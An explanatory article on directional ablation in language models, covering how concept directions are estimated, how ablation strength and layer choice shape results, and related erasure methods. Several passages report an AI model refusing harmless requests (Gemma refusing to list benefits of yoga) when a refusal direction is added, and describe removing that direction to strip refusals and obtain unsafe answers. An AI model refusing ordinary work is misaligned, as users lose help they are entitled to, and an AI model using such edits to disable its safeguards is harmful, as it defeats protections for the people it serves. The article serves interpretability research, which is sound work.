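# How layer and strength shape the effect of removing a concept direction from a language model

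## Concept directions and what it means to remove one

Directional ablation is a method in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers first estimate a direction in a language model's internal activations that tracks a concept, such as sadness, the truth of a statement, or the model's tendency to refuse a request. They then subtract that direction while the model runs and examine the resulting text. If the behaviour connected with the concept disappears, they take this as evidence that the model relies on the direction. The value of this evidence depends on which layers they subtract the direction from and how much of it they remove.

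### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as a fixed embedding for that token and then passes through a stack of layers (18 in a small chat model, 80 in some large ones). A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

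stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. It is a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. A later layer can also add back what an experimenter removed.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Greedy decoding always appends the token with the highest logit and runs the model again, so the same prompt always gets the same response. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the response can vary between runs.

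### Estimating a direction

A concept direction is a unit vector in the residual stream, and an activation's component along it tracks a concept. Researchers usually compute the direction as a difference of means. They run the model on texts with the concept and texts without it, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose that three happy sentences give the activations (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 7), and three neutral sentences give (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The class means are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Their difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). An activation's component along this direction is its dot product with the unit vector; for (5, 5) it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.0. The happy sentences have components of 7.2, 7.0 and 9.2, and the neutral ones have 2.2, 3.6 and 2.6,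 so this component alone separates the two classes. The layer that supplied the activations is called the extraction layer, and a different layer would generally give a different vector.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two classes, including those the researcher didn't intend. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) estimated a direction for pain in 25 open-weight models and measured its cosine similarity with a direction for fear (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The similarity averaged 0.12 when the controls for pain included frightening sentences, but rose to 0.58 when they built both directions against neutral sentences. What a concept direction represents therefore depends partly on the contrast set.

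### Removing a direction and adding one

Even if a component separates two classes, the model may not use it. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched off single units in trained image classifiers and compared the damage with how selectively each unit responded to one class of image. The correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

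So researchers test a direction by changing activations. Directional ablation subtracts some or all of an activation's component along the concept direction, to test whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour. Addition puts the vector into activations that lacked it, to test whether the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour. In the example, adding (3, 4) to the neutral activation (1, 2) gives (4, 6), the same activation as one of the happy sentences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, qualifies both inferences, saying that ablation suggests necessity on a distribution of inputs and addition suggests sufficiency in a context.

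An added vector may skip the computation that would normally produce it, in which case a successful result shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model ever produces it on its own. Removal is harder to interpret when it has no effect, because there are several possible causes. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two of them as reasons to prefer addition, which avoids both. Other features may carry the same behaviour, and the model may recover the deleted information from another token.

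A more basic problem is that deleting a direction may not remove the information it carries. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested this in small sequence models using probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a variable from the activations. Jiang deleted a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. In a transformer that tracks how deeply brackets nest, the new probe scored 1.000, as the old one had, although the deletion lowered the model's task accuracy by close to a third. This can happen when the network stores a variable more than once. If it stores y as (y, y) and the probe uses the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which another probe can recover y without loss. On two other tasks, parity and the composition of permutations, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, while deleting all the directions found by successive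 probes reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten cases.

A difference of means works better than a probe on Jiang's example. When y is 0 or 1, the class means are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so their difference lies along the diagonal and removing it deletes both copies. In general, full removal at the extraction layer makes the two class means equal on the data used to compute them (in the happy and neutral example, both become (0.32, −0.24)). But classes with equal means can still differ in other ways, such as their spread, and the concept may lie along a different direction at another layer. The objection therefore still applies to a difference of means, though less strongly than to probes.

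Removing a direction can also have no effect because the model wasn't showing the relevant behaviour to begin with. Tagliabue and colleagues found that adding their pain direction changed the output of all 25 models, from vague discomfort at low doses to declarations of worthlessness at higher ones, but removing it changed nothing in 24 of them. The exception was the small Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which took hostile messages for jokes in 26 of 100 replies after both versions of the direction were removed, and in none before. The lack of change in the other models doesn't show that the direction has no role. As Tagliabue and colleagues warn, the unaltered models expressed no distress, and removal can test whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour only if that behaviour is present at the start.

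### Refusal in thirteen chat models

Refusal meets that condition unusually well. Chat models decline nearly all plainly harmful requests and hardly any harmless ones, so removal and addition each have a clear baseline to change. This is partly why directional ablation became a standard tool through a result about refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers, then kept one vector, chosen by its effects on separate validation prompts.

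Removing the direction lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions and led to unsafe answers. The models also refused harmless requests when the vector was added. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and his co-authors concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

The same paper also supports a more cautious reading. It presents its work as an existence proof and acknowledges that the "refusal direction" might instead represent harm or danger. The effect of removing the direction also varied with the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation). Across 12 system prompts, the altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 30.0% of test requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points. For Qwen 7B, the average was 76.7% and the standard deviation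 was 5.9 points. "Necessary" therefore has to mean necessary on some distribution of prompts, and for Llama-2 the choice of distribution mattered a great deal.

Arditi and colleagues added the vector only at the layer it was extracted from, but they removed the direction completely, at every layer and token position. Later work on other behaviours has mostly followed this pattern. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimated a direction for derailed responses at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and removed it at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses, respectively.

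In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) examined how a model's earlier yes-or-no answer influences its answer to a second question about the same thing. For example, a model told that it has just called chess a sport may become more likely to call chess physically demanding. Armstrong removed one shared direction across a band of layers by setting the component along it to its average value on ordinary text instead of to zero. This left at most 17% of the influence in each of 22 models, while removing a random direction left most of it.

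These are good reasons to think that single directions matter for several different behaviours. But removing a direction at all layers, or over a wide band of them, cannot show which layers were needed. Removing it at full strength only compares the untouched model with the model without the component, so it does not show what happens when an experimenter subtracts a quarter or half of the component.

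### Graded and all-or-nothing effects

The ablation strength, s, is the fraction of the component that is subtracted. Setting s to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 removes the whole component. The experimenter measures the effect with a readout, such as a logit difference, a probability or a judged response. The response curve plots this readout against strength. An effect is graded if the readout passes through stable intermediate values as strength rises, and all-or-nothing if it jumps between two states at a threshold, with few values in between.

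Removing the direction at full strength left 9 of the 21 derailed responses still derailed. This partial effect is not enough to show that the effect is graded, because it is equally consistent with removal weakening every derailment somewhat or eliminating some and leaving the others unchanged.

The labels "graded" and "all-or-nothing" mean little until we say what the readout describes. It may describe a single token, a single response, repeated responses to one prompt, or a set of prompts, and the same intervention can be graded at one of these levels and all-or-nothing at another. Suppose an invented model answers only Yes or No, and its log-odds of Yes (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Yes to that of No) fall linearly as strength rises. Four prompts start at log-odds of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the log-odds for each have fallen by 8 at full strength. The first three rows below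 follow the prompt that starts at 3.

| Ablation strength | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of Yes | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Greedy answer | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expected Yes answers in 100 samples | 95 | 73 | 27 | 5 | 1 |
| Greedy Yes answers over the four prompts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At the token level, the effect is gradual. The greedy answer flips once, between 0.25 and 0.5, with no intermediate value. Sampling the same prompt 100 times produces intermediate values again. Every answer counted in the last row is all-or-nothing, and the row declines steadily only because the four prompts flip at different strengths. A smooth curve over a set of prompts is therefore not evidence that any single response changes by degrees.

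Published readouts cover all of these levels, sometimes within one paper. Arditi and colleagues used the log-odds of the tokens that typically open a refusal as a quick measure for a single prompt. They also scored each full greedy response 1 or 0 according to whether it contained a stock refusal phrase, and reported the rate over 100 prompts. The score for each response can take only two values, whatever happens inside the model, while Armstrong's readout, a shift in log-odds, can take any value in between. The phrase-matching score can also miss what a reader would notice. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model replied with evidence that it is round, and the score counted this as no refusal.

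With longer texts, even the choice between two reasonable measures can change how large the effect appears. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that removing directions for emotions such as anger and sadness at full strength made emotion words in short stories 17% rarer on average, while the share of stories that a judge still assigned to the emotion fell by 2.9 percentage points. The first figure is a relative change and the second an absolute one, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, the word counts suggest a moderate effect, while the judge's labels suggest almost none.

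## Ablation at one point and what its strength measures

The smallest possible removal changes one activation, at one layer and one token position. Let h be that activation and u the concept direction, so that h·u is the component of h along u. Any activation splits into a part along u, equal to (h·u)u, and a remainder at right angles to it. Directional ablation leaves the remainder alone and subtracts a fraction s of the part along u:

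h' = h − s(h·u)u

Since u has length 1, taking the dot product of both sides with u gives the new component:

h'·u = (1 − s)(h·u)

The happy activation (5, 5) from the earlier example has a component of 7 along u = (0.6, 0.8). A strength of 0.5 halves the component to 3.5 and moves the activation to (2.9, 2.2). A strength of 1 reduces the component to 0 and moves the activation to (0.8, −0.6). A strength of 2 changes the component to −7 and moves the activation to (−3.4, −6.2), the mirror image of the original. This reflected activation has the same length as the original, but ablation has moved it twice as far as a strength of 1 would. A strength above 1 therefore gives later layers a component of the opposite sign, which is more than removing the concept. A negative strength makes the existing component larger.

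### The dose depends on the input

Ablation at strength s moves an activation h by a distance of s|h·u|, where h·u is the activation's component along the concept direction u. The same strength therefore moves different activations by different distances. At half strength, an activation with a component of 7 moves by 3.5, and one with a component of 0.2 moves by 0.1. An activation with no component along u doesn't move at any strength.

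The apparent selectivity that this property gives ablation comes entirely from the direction. *Centered Ablation* points out that the strength multiplies every activation's component by the same factor. If the component is half as large on unrelated text as on the target text, ablation changes the unrelated text's activations half as much at every strength s.

Unlike ablation, adding a vector, h' = h + αv, shifts every activation by the same αv, whatever the activation already contains. If an experimenter subtracts 7u from every activation to remove happiness, an activation with a component of 7 along u ends at 0, as under full ablation, but one that started at 0 ends at −7. Subtracting a fixed vector can therefore disturb prompts that ablation leaves unchanged.

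*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes when it is best to shift every activation by the same vector. If the activations of two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread and different centres, adding the difference of the means to every point maps one cloud onto the other with the least movement. Real activations often form several clusters instead, so a single shift suits some inputs better than others.

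### Units of strength

Another drawback of the coefficient α is that its meaning changes from layer to layer, because the norm (the length) of the residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that the norm of the activations rose exponentially with depth in every model it tested. *Selective Steering* (2026) found uneven growth in Qwen2.5-7B, with the norm rising rapidly in the early layers, staying stable in the middle and rising steeply near the output.

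Length matters because most models rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. The effect of an added vector therefore depends on its length relative to the activation's. A vector of length 10 is a fifth as long as an activation of length 50, but a twentieth as long as one of length 200. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that one fixed coefficient could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

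The usual remedy is to state the size of the added vector relative to the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* multiplies the coefficient by the norm of each activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a fraction of the norm at the layer, mainly so that results from small and large models can be compared. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) runs its experiments with the raw coefficient and reports the relative size beside it.

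How much an activation's norm differs from its layer's typical norm depends on the model. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) measured the norm at the last token of many prompts. In Llama and Qwen models, the norms within a layer were mostly close together from the middle layers on, while in Gemma models they varied much more at most layers. Adding a fixed vector at one layer of a Gemma model therefore rotates some activations much more than others.

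Even a relative scale may not make two layers equivalent. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured a norm of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. The study scaled its steering by this norm, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24, where the text became incoherent. The paper attributes this to the stronger push. But if the push grew in proportion to the norm, its relative size was the same at both layers, so something else about the later layer probably contributed.

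Ablation strength is a fraction, so it avoids the problem of raw units. Tripling an activation's length also triples its component and the amount that ablation subtracts, so the result is identical after rescaling. Removing half of the component is therefore meaningful at any layer of any model.

The same strength s can change activations by different amounts at different layers. The distance moved, as a share of the activation's length, is s times the absolute cosine between the activation h and the direction u. Fully removing a component of 10 changes an activation of length 100 by 10% and one of length 20 by 50%. A layer may therefore show a weak effect at s = 1 simply because the direction made up little of the activation there. A report that compares layers should give the relative size of the change as well as s.

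### Where zero lies

Full removal sets the component to zero, which does not necessarily make the concept absent, since text without the concept can have a component well away from zero. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) object that researchers usually assume without justification that the origin of the activation space, where every component is zero, is a neutral default. They argue that typical activations are often far from the origin and that the typical level of most behaviours in a network is not "none".

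Suppose that the mean component is 6 in text with the concept and 2 in text without it. Full ablation moves both classes to 0, which is below the average of either. The model may then receive activations unlike any it met in training. Marshall and his co-authors propose affine concept editing, which replaces the component with its average in text without the concept. In this example the edited component is 2. If c is that average, the operation is

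h' = h − (h·u − c)u

The operation is called affine because the constant c can move the zero vector, which a linear operation always leaves at zero. *Centered Ablation* writes the partial version as h' = h − s(h·u − c)u, which moves the component along u a fraction s of the way towards c.

Plain ablation at s = 2/3 (about 0.67) also brings the average prompt with the concept from 6 to 2, but only for that average, as the table shows for three prompts.

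| Operation | Component starts at 9 | Starts at 6 | Starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, s = 0.67 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Ablation, s = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting a fixed 4 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Affine edit, s = 0.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Affine edit, s = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five operations give the same result on the middle prompt, so measuring only average activations couldn't distinguish them. Only the affine edit leaves the activation of the typical prompt without the concept unchanged.

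If the mean component is m₁ with the concept and m₀ without it, plain ablation moves m₁ to m₀ at strength s = 1 − m₀/m₁. Full removal (s = 1) therefore reaches the concept-free mean only when m₀ is zero. *Selective Steering* projected activations for harmful and harmless requests onto one direction in Qwen2.5-7B. In the early layers both classes lay near zero, so there was little to remove. In the middle layers the harmful requests had positive components and the harmless ones negative components. If the means were 4 and −2, full removal would stop at zero, between the two classes, and reaching the harmless mean would take s = 1.5. Full removal can therefore go too far at one layer and not far enough at another.

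Affine concept editing can also add the concept, in an amount set by α. Let r be the difference between the class means before scaling to length 1. Adding αr after the removal gives an average component of 2 at α = 0 and 6 at α = 1. Marshall and colleagues wanted α to determine where an activation ends rather than how far it moves, so that a given α would produce the same amount of the behaviour from any prompt. They tested this on refusal in ten models, editing one layer near the middle of each. The method controlled the response more consistently than plain addition did, but not perfectly. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts came closest together at values of α slightly below 0 and slightly above 1.

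Marshall and colleagues' clearest evidence that the zero point matters comes from one recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens with attention. Plain ablation made this model produce digits, punctuation and fragments of words. When they restored the constant c, it wrote coherent text again. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues set the component to zero in 13 transformers, and none showed a comparable breakdown. Setting a component to zero can therefore be destructive, but one model is too little evidence to estimate how often.

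Setting the average correctly does not protect every prompt. *Centered Ablation* studied activations after the last layer, where they cluster around one shared direction far from the origin. In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests overlapped with this shared direction. Its average cosine was 0.32 with activations for harmful requests and −0.28 with those for harmless ones, so plain ablation changed both kinds considerably. Plain ablation also substantially changed 44% of the answers to harmless prompts.

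The constant c brings the average dose on harmless prompts to zero, but those prompts still differ in how far they extend along the shared direction, and the edit removes each prompt's deviation from the average. *Centered Ablation* proposes removing the shared direction from u before ablating, which lowered the share of harmless answers rewritten to 26%. On the three models with the greatest overlap, the method with the constant rewrote between 39 and 46 percentage points more harmless answers than this alternative did, so the choices of zero point and direction are not independent.

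### Erasing what a classifier can read

Directional ablation is meant to change what the model does. A related group of methods, called concept erasure, is meant to make a concept undecodable, usually by linear classifiers. The two goals overlap only at full strength.

*Null It Out* (2020) describes the older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). An experimenter trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left until new classifiers do no better than chance. The repetition is necessary because several directions can each carry part of the information, as Jiang's successive probes showed.

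*Null It Out* also notes that no invertible operation can hide a concept from linear classifiers. Partial ablation is invertible, so it can't hide the concept. At s = 0.5, average components of 6 and 2 along u become 3 and 1, and a classifier can recover the originals exactly by doubling its weight on u. At s = 2, they become −6 and −2, and the classifier only needs to flip the sign of that weight. Partial ablation can still change the model's behaviour, because the later layers aren't retrained to compensate. So if a new probe reads the concept perfectly after half of it is removed, that doesn't mean the ablation failed.

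*LEACE* (2023) bases its method, least-squares concept erasure, on a proof that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because the average convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction, which for a linear classifier is its prediction at the class mean. If the means are equal, this prediction is the same for every class, so the classifier does no better than if it gave every input that answer.

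One direction is therefore enough for a concept with two classes. EleutherAI's *diff in means*, a post by the research group behind LEACE, states that neutralising the difference of means is necessary and sufficient. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on gender in word embeddings. One projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, although INLP did better on one test of biased associations.

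Full ablation of an exact difference of means is thus already a form of linear erasure at the extraction layer. LEACE adds the requirement that the activations change as little as possible. Let δ be the difference of the two class means, μ the mean of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. If Σ is invertible, the general LEACE formula reduces for two classes to

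h' = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·δ] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ

Replacing w with δ gives full ablation again, with μ as the zero point. LEACE and ablation therefore move an activation along the same line, but they compute the distance differently.

For example, suppose that the first coordinate of an activation contains the concept plus the topic of the text, while the second contains only the topic. If the topic is unrelated to the concept and averages zero, the class means differ only in the first coordinate. Ablation sets that coordinate to zero, which also deletes the topic from it. LEACE isolates the concept by taking the first coordinate minus the second, and removes only that, leaving the topic in both coordinates. LEACE also preserves the overall mean, so if the classes are equal in size and their first coordinates average 6 and 2, both average 4 afterward.

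With more than two classes, the choice of removal method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* compared its method with INLP on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left classifiers able to predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. When applied to one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. An experimenter who used only INLP would have located the model's use of grammar five layers too early, or at least at a layer where losing several hundred unrelated dimensions could explain the damage.

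The size of the edit matters even between methods that both satisfy the theorem. *LEACE* also removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features. Removing random subspaces left the error at 0.69. The extra damage from SAL probably comes from its effect on features other than part of speech.

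*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can rank members of the two classes better than chance even when the class means are equal. For example, if one class has components 0, 0 and 0 and the other has −1, −1 and 2, both means are 0, but a member of the second class scores lower than a member of the first in two thirds of all pairs. Nonlinear layers can also use such differences in the shape of the distributions.

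Better erasure also doesn't mean better control of behaviour. In preliminary tests on refusal, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE and similar techniques didn't improve on their simpler projection and often made the results worse. *Centered Ablation* compared several directions for the same behaviour and found that ablating the one that best separated the classes was the least effective. That direction comes from linear discriminant analysis and estimates w in the formula above.

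### When an edit to the weights does the same thing

All of these operations change activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues show that full removal everywhere is equivalent to a permanent change in the model's weights. A write here means any vector that the model adds to the residual stream, which is either the token's embedding or the output of an attention or MLP block. Each block's output has the form Wa + b, where a is the block's internal activation, W is a weight matrix and b is a bias that may be zero. The operation P removes the whole component along u, so Px = x − (u·x)u.

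The edited model replaces every W with PW and every b with Pb, and does the same to the embeddings. The proof that it matches the ablated model goes through the writes in order:

1. After the embedding, both models hold the same vector, because one removes u from the stream and the other from the embedding itself.
2. Suppose that both hold the same vector x after some number of writes. This x has no component along u, so Px = x.
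3. Both blocks that come next read the same stream, so they compute the same internal activation a.
4. The ablated model adds Wa + b and then removes u, which gives P(x + Wa + b) = x + PWa + Pb. The edited model adds PWa + Pb directly and reaches the same vector.

By induction, the two models agree after every write and produce the same logits. This holds even if the removal strongly changes the outputs of later blocks, because those outputs change identically in both models.

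The second step fails if s is not 1, because the stream then still contains some of u. Suppose for simplicity that two writes contribute fixed components of 4 and 2 along u. Editing the weights to halve each write leaves 2 + 1 = 3. Halving the whole stream after each write leaves 2 after the first write and (2 + 2)/2 = 2 after the second, because the second ablation also shrinks what remained from the first. Repeated partial removal from the stream therefore compounds, unlike the corresponding weight edit.

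Restricting the removal to part of the model also breaks the equivalence. If earlier layers have built up a component of 4 along the direction and one layer adds 2, ablation after that layer removes all 6, but editing that layer's weights removes only the 2. Edited weights also act on every token, so they can't reproduce a removal at selected positions. The proof also assumes that each block adds its output directly, but some architectures first rescale each coordinate of the output, which can reintroduce the direction. For example, the vector (0.8, −0.6) has no component along (0.6, 0.8), but doubling its second coordinate gives (0.8, −1.2), whose component is −0.48.

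*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyses edits to an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention block. Removing a unit direction q from the head's internal activation a changes its write from Wa to Wa − (q·a)Wq. This formula is exact for the head, but other blocks may still write along the same direction, and the MLP in the same layer reads the altered stream and changes its own output. Across 39 edits of small transformers trained on an artificial task, a calculation that ignored the MLP's change predicted the edited network less accurately when that change was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

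## Removing the direction at one layer at a time

In a single-layer sweep, researchers remove the direction at one layer, measure the change in the output, and repeat this for each of the other layers. The resulting profile of effect against depth shows, at least partly, which layers mattered. Removing the direction at every layer at once can't show this.

A sweep has five steps:

1. Record the readout on a set of test prompts with the model unaltered.
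2. Estimate a direction at each layer from a separate set of prompts.
3. Run the test prompts again and subtract the direction at one layer only. All later layers compute as usual on the altered stream.
4. Subtract random directions at the same layer, to find out how much any disturbance there would cost.
5. Restore the model and move to the next layer.

An invented five-layer model shows how we can expect the effect of removing the direction to vary by layer. Layer 2 adds 4 units along the concept direction, and layer 3 adds another 2. Layers 4 and 5 each read the component along that direction and add half of it to an output score, which is 6 without intervention.

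| Removal after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component present before removal | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Change in output score | 0 | −4 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Component left at the end of the stream | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the direction has the largest effect after layer 3, where the component is complete and no layer has used it yet. Removal after layer 1 is too early because later layers write the concept anyway, and removal after layer 5 is too late because layers 4 and 5 have already turned the component into output. Layer 3 itself contributes little, since layer 2 writes two thirds of the component and layers 4 and 5 convert it.

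In this model, a classifier could decode the concept after any layer from 2 to 5, but removing the direction changes the output only when done after layers 2 to 4. In a real model, the direction also changes from layer to layer, so some layers may give a better estimate of it than others. The best layers for decoding the concept, estimating its direction and removing that direction can all be different.

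### Decodability without dependence in audio models

An audio language model adds a speech front end to a text language model, usually one already trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) searched the layers of five such models to find where refusal depends on a direction that separates harmful from benign requests. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 layers in its language model. They took 588 harmful requests from safety benchmarks, paired each with a benign request about the same subject, and converted them all to speech.

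For each layer they tested, they computed a difference-of-means direction at the last position of the prompt. They then removed that direction from the same layer at all token positions, one layer per run, and rescaled each activation to its original length. They measured the refusal margin, which is the log-odds of the tokens that typically open a refusal against those that typically open a compliant answer. They tested on 238 pairs from four categories of harm that they had not used to estimate the directions.

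The unaltered model had an average margin of 6.85 on the harmful requests. Removal changed it as follows:

| Layer | 8 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in refusal margin | −0.10 | −2.51 | −7.10 | −9.19 | −5.43 |

Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. Foo and Lee also measured decodability, which is how often a randomly chosen harmful request has a larger component along the direction than a randomly chosen benign one. It was at least 0.997 at every layer in their main sweep (8, 14, 16 and 20), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A researcher who picked a layer by decodability would have had no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 8, although removing the direction at layer 16 had about 70 times the effect.

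The near-perfect decoding is partly an artifact of how the prompts were written. The benign requests came from a fixed set of templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary commands, so wording alone could distinguish the two classes. When the researchers estimated the directions again with naturally phrased benign requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, and the effect at layer 8 was −0.03. Removing the direction therefore still had a much larger effect at layer 16 than at layer 8, but most of the original layer 16 effect depended on which benign requests were used.

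Two further tests, in the speech front end, also gave null results. Removing one direction at the projector, which passes the audio representation to the language model, changed the margin by −0.013, and removing 16 directions there changed it by −0.14. The model did use the audio, since setting the encoder's output to zero changed the margin by −4.7 on 16 clips. These null results are therefore evidence about the directions tested, but not about the projector as a whole.

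Removing a direction inside the encoder also had no effect, but Foo and Lee discount this result because only 2–3% of the removed component would have remained after the encoder's last normalisation and pooling steps. The language model therefore received almost the same input with or without the removal.

### Where a probe reads best and where removal costs most

Decodability can also peak at a layer where removing the direction no longer has much effect. Jiang fine-tuned three small pretrained models to track how deeply brackets are nested, fitted a probe at every layer, and removed the probe's direction at that same layer. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M are transformers with 12 and 24 layers, and Mamba-130M is a recurrent model with 24 layers. Layers count from 0, and the ranges are standard deviations over four fine-tuning runs.

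| Model | Layer with the best probe | Layer where removal costs most | Accuracy lost there (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 (98.8% correct) | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 (98.8% correct) | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 (99.0% correct) | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

At layer 23 of Mamba-130M, where the probe did best, removing the direction caused a loss of only 0.67 points. The order was the same in all three models. The exact peaks are less certain, particularly in Pythia-410M, where the standard deviation exceeds the average loss.

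The five-layer example explains both these results and the audio results, which seem opposite because the audio models made the concept decodable well before removing its direction mattered. A concept becomes decodable when the information first reaches the stream, and it can stay decodable to the end because nothing has to erase it. The model depends on the component only from when it forms the component until it finishes using it.

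The choice of "best" probe layer may also be arbitrary. In Jiang's smaller four-layer models, probes for nesting depth scored 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the choice depended on how the software broke ties. For a four-layer Mamba, it picked layer 2 in some training runs and layer 3 in others. Removal reduced the accuracy above chance by 12–14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the other. Averaging the runs would make this difference between layers look like variation between models. To avoid the problem, Jiang took the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy was within half a point of the best.

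A profile can also shift if the vector a researcher probes differs from the one they change. Each Mamba block returns its output separately from the stream that preceded it, so a researcher who saves only the stream is one block behind. Jiang measured the resulting error at 31% of the vector's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. In Pythia models, the usual software setting for saving every layer's activations returns a normalised vector in place of the last layer's stream. These errors are largest near the output, where probes often do best.

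A model may still use a variable even if removing one direction has little effect at any layer, because other directions may also encode that variable. On parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), the largest drop from removing one direction in Pythia-160M was 3.6 ± 6.4 points. But removing up to 256 successive probe directions at a single layer eliminated 71% of the same model's accuracy above chance, compared with 2.4% for 256 random directions. In Mamba-130M, the corresponding losses were 89% and 1.3%.

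### Which layer's direction to remove

So far, each layer has had its own direction. The alternative is to estimate one direction at a chosen extraction layer and remove it at the others, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* did with its layer-40 direction. In a single-layer sweep, removing a fixed direction can have a weak effect at some layer simply because that layer represents the concept along a different direction.

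Two papers by one independent researcher indicate how large this problem is. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) computes a separation score at every layer by dividing the distance between the two class means by the typical spread within a class. For the happy and neutral sentences used earlier, the means are 5 apart and the spread is about 1.15, so the separation is about 4.3. The score often peaks at several depths. Henry divides the model at the low points between peaks and calls each resulting stretch of layers a concept allocation zone. A concept had 2.2 zones per model on average.

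In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how far the direction turns within a zone for 17 concepts, including certainty, negation and sarcasm, in 29 base models (models without chat training). The cosine between the directions at the start and end of a zone averaged 0.285, and it was below 0.1 in 15% of the 493 concept-model combinations. Estimation error probably explains little of this turning. When Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, the cosine between the two estimates averaged 0.970 across seven models. However, that check used the layers with the best separation, and estimates from the start of a zone are likely to be noisier. The 0.285 average also depends on where the method sets the zone boundaries, because directions turn less within short zones.

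If the concept directions at the start and end of a zone have a cosine of 0.285, a sweep that uses the starting direction throughout would reduce the distance between the class means at the end by only about 4%, because the square root of 1 − 0.285² is 0.96. The concept would remain almost intact, which could lead to the wrong conclusion that it was unnecessary at the late layer.

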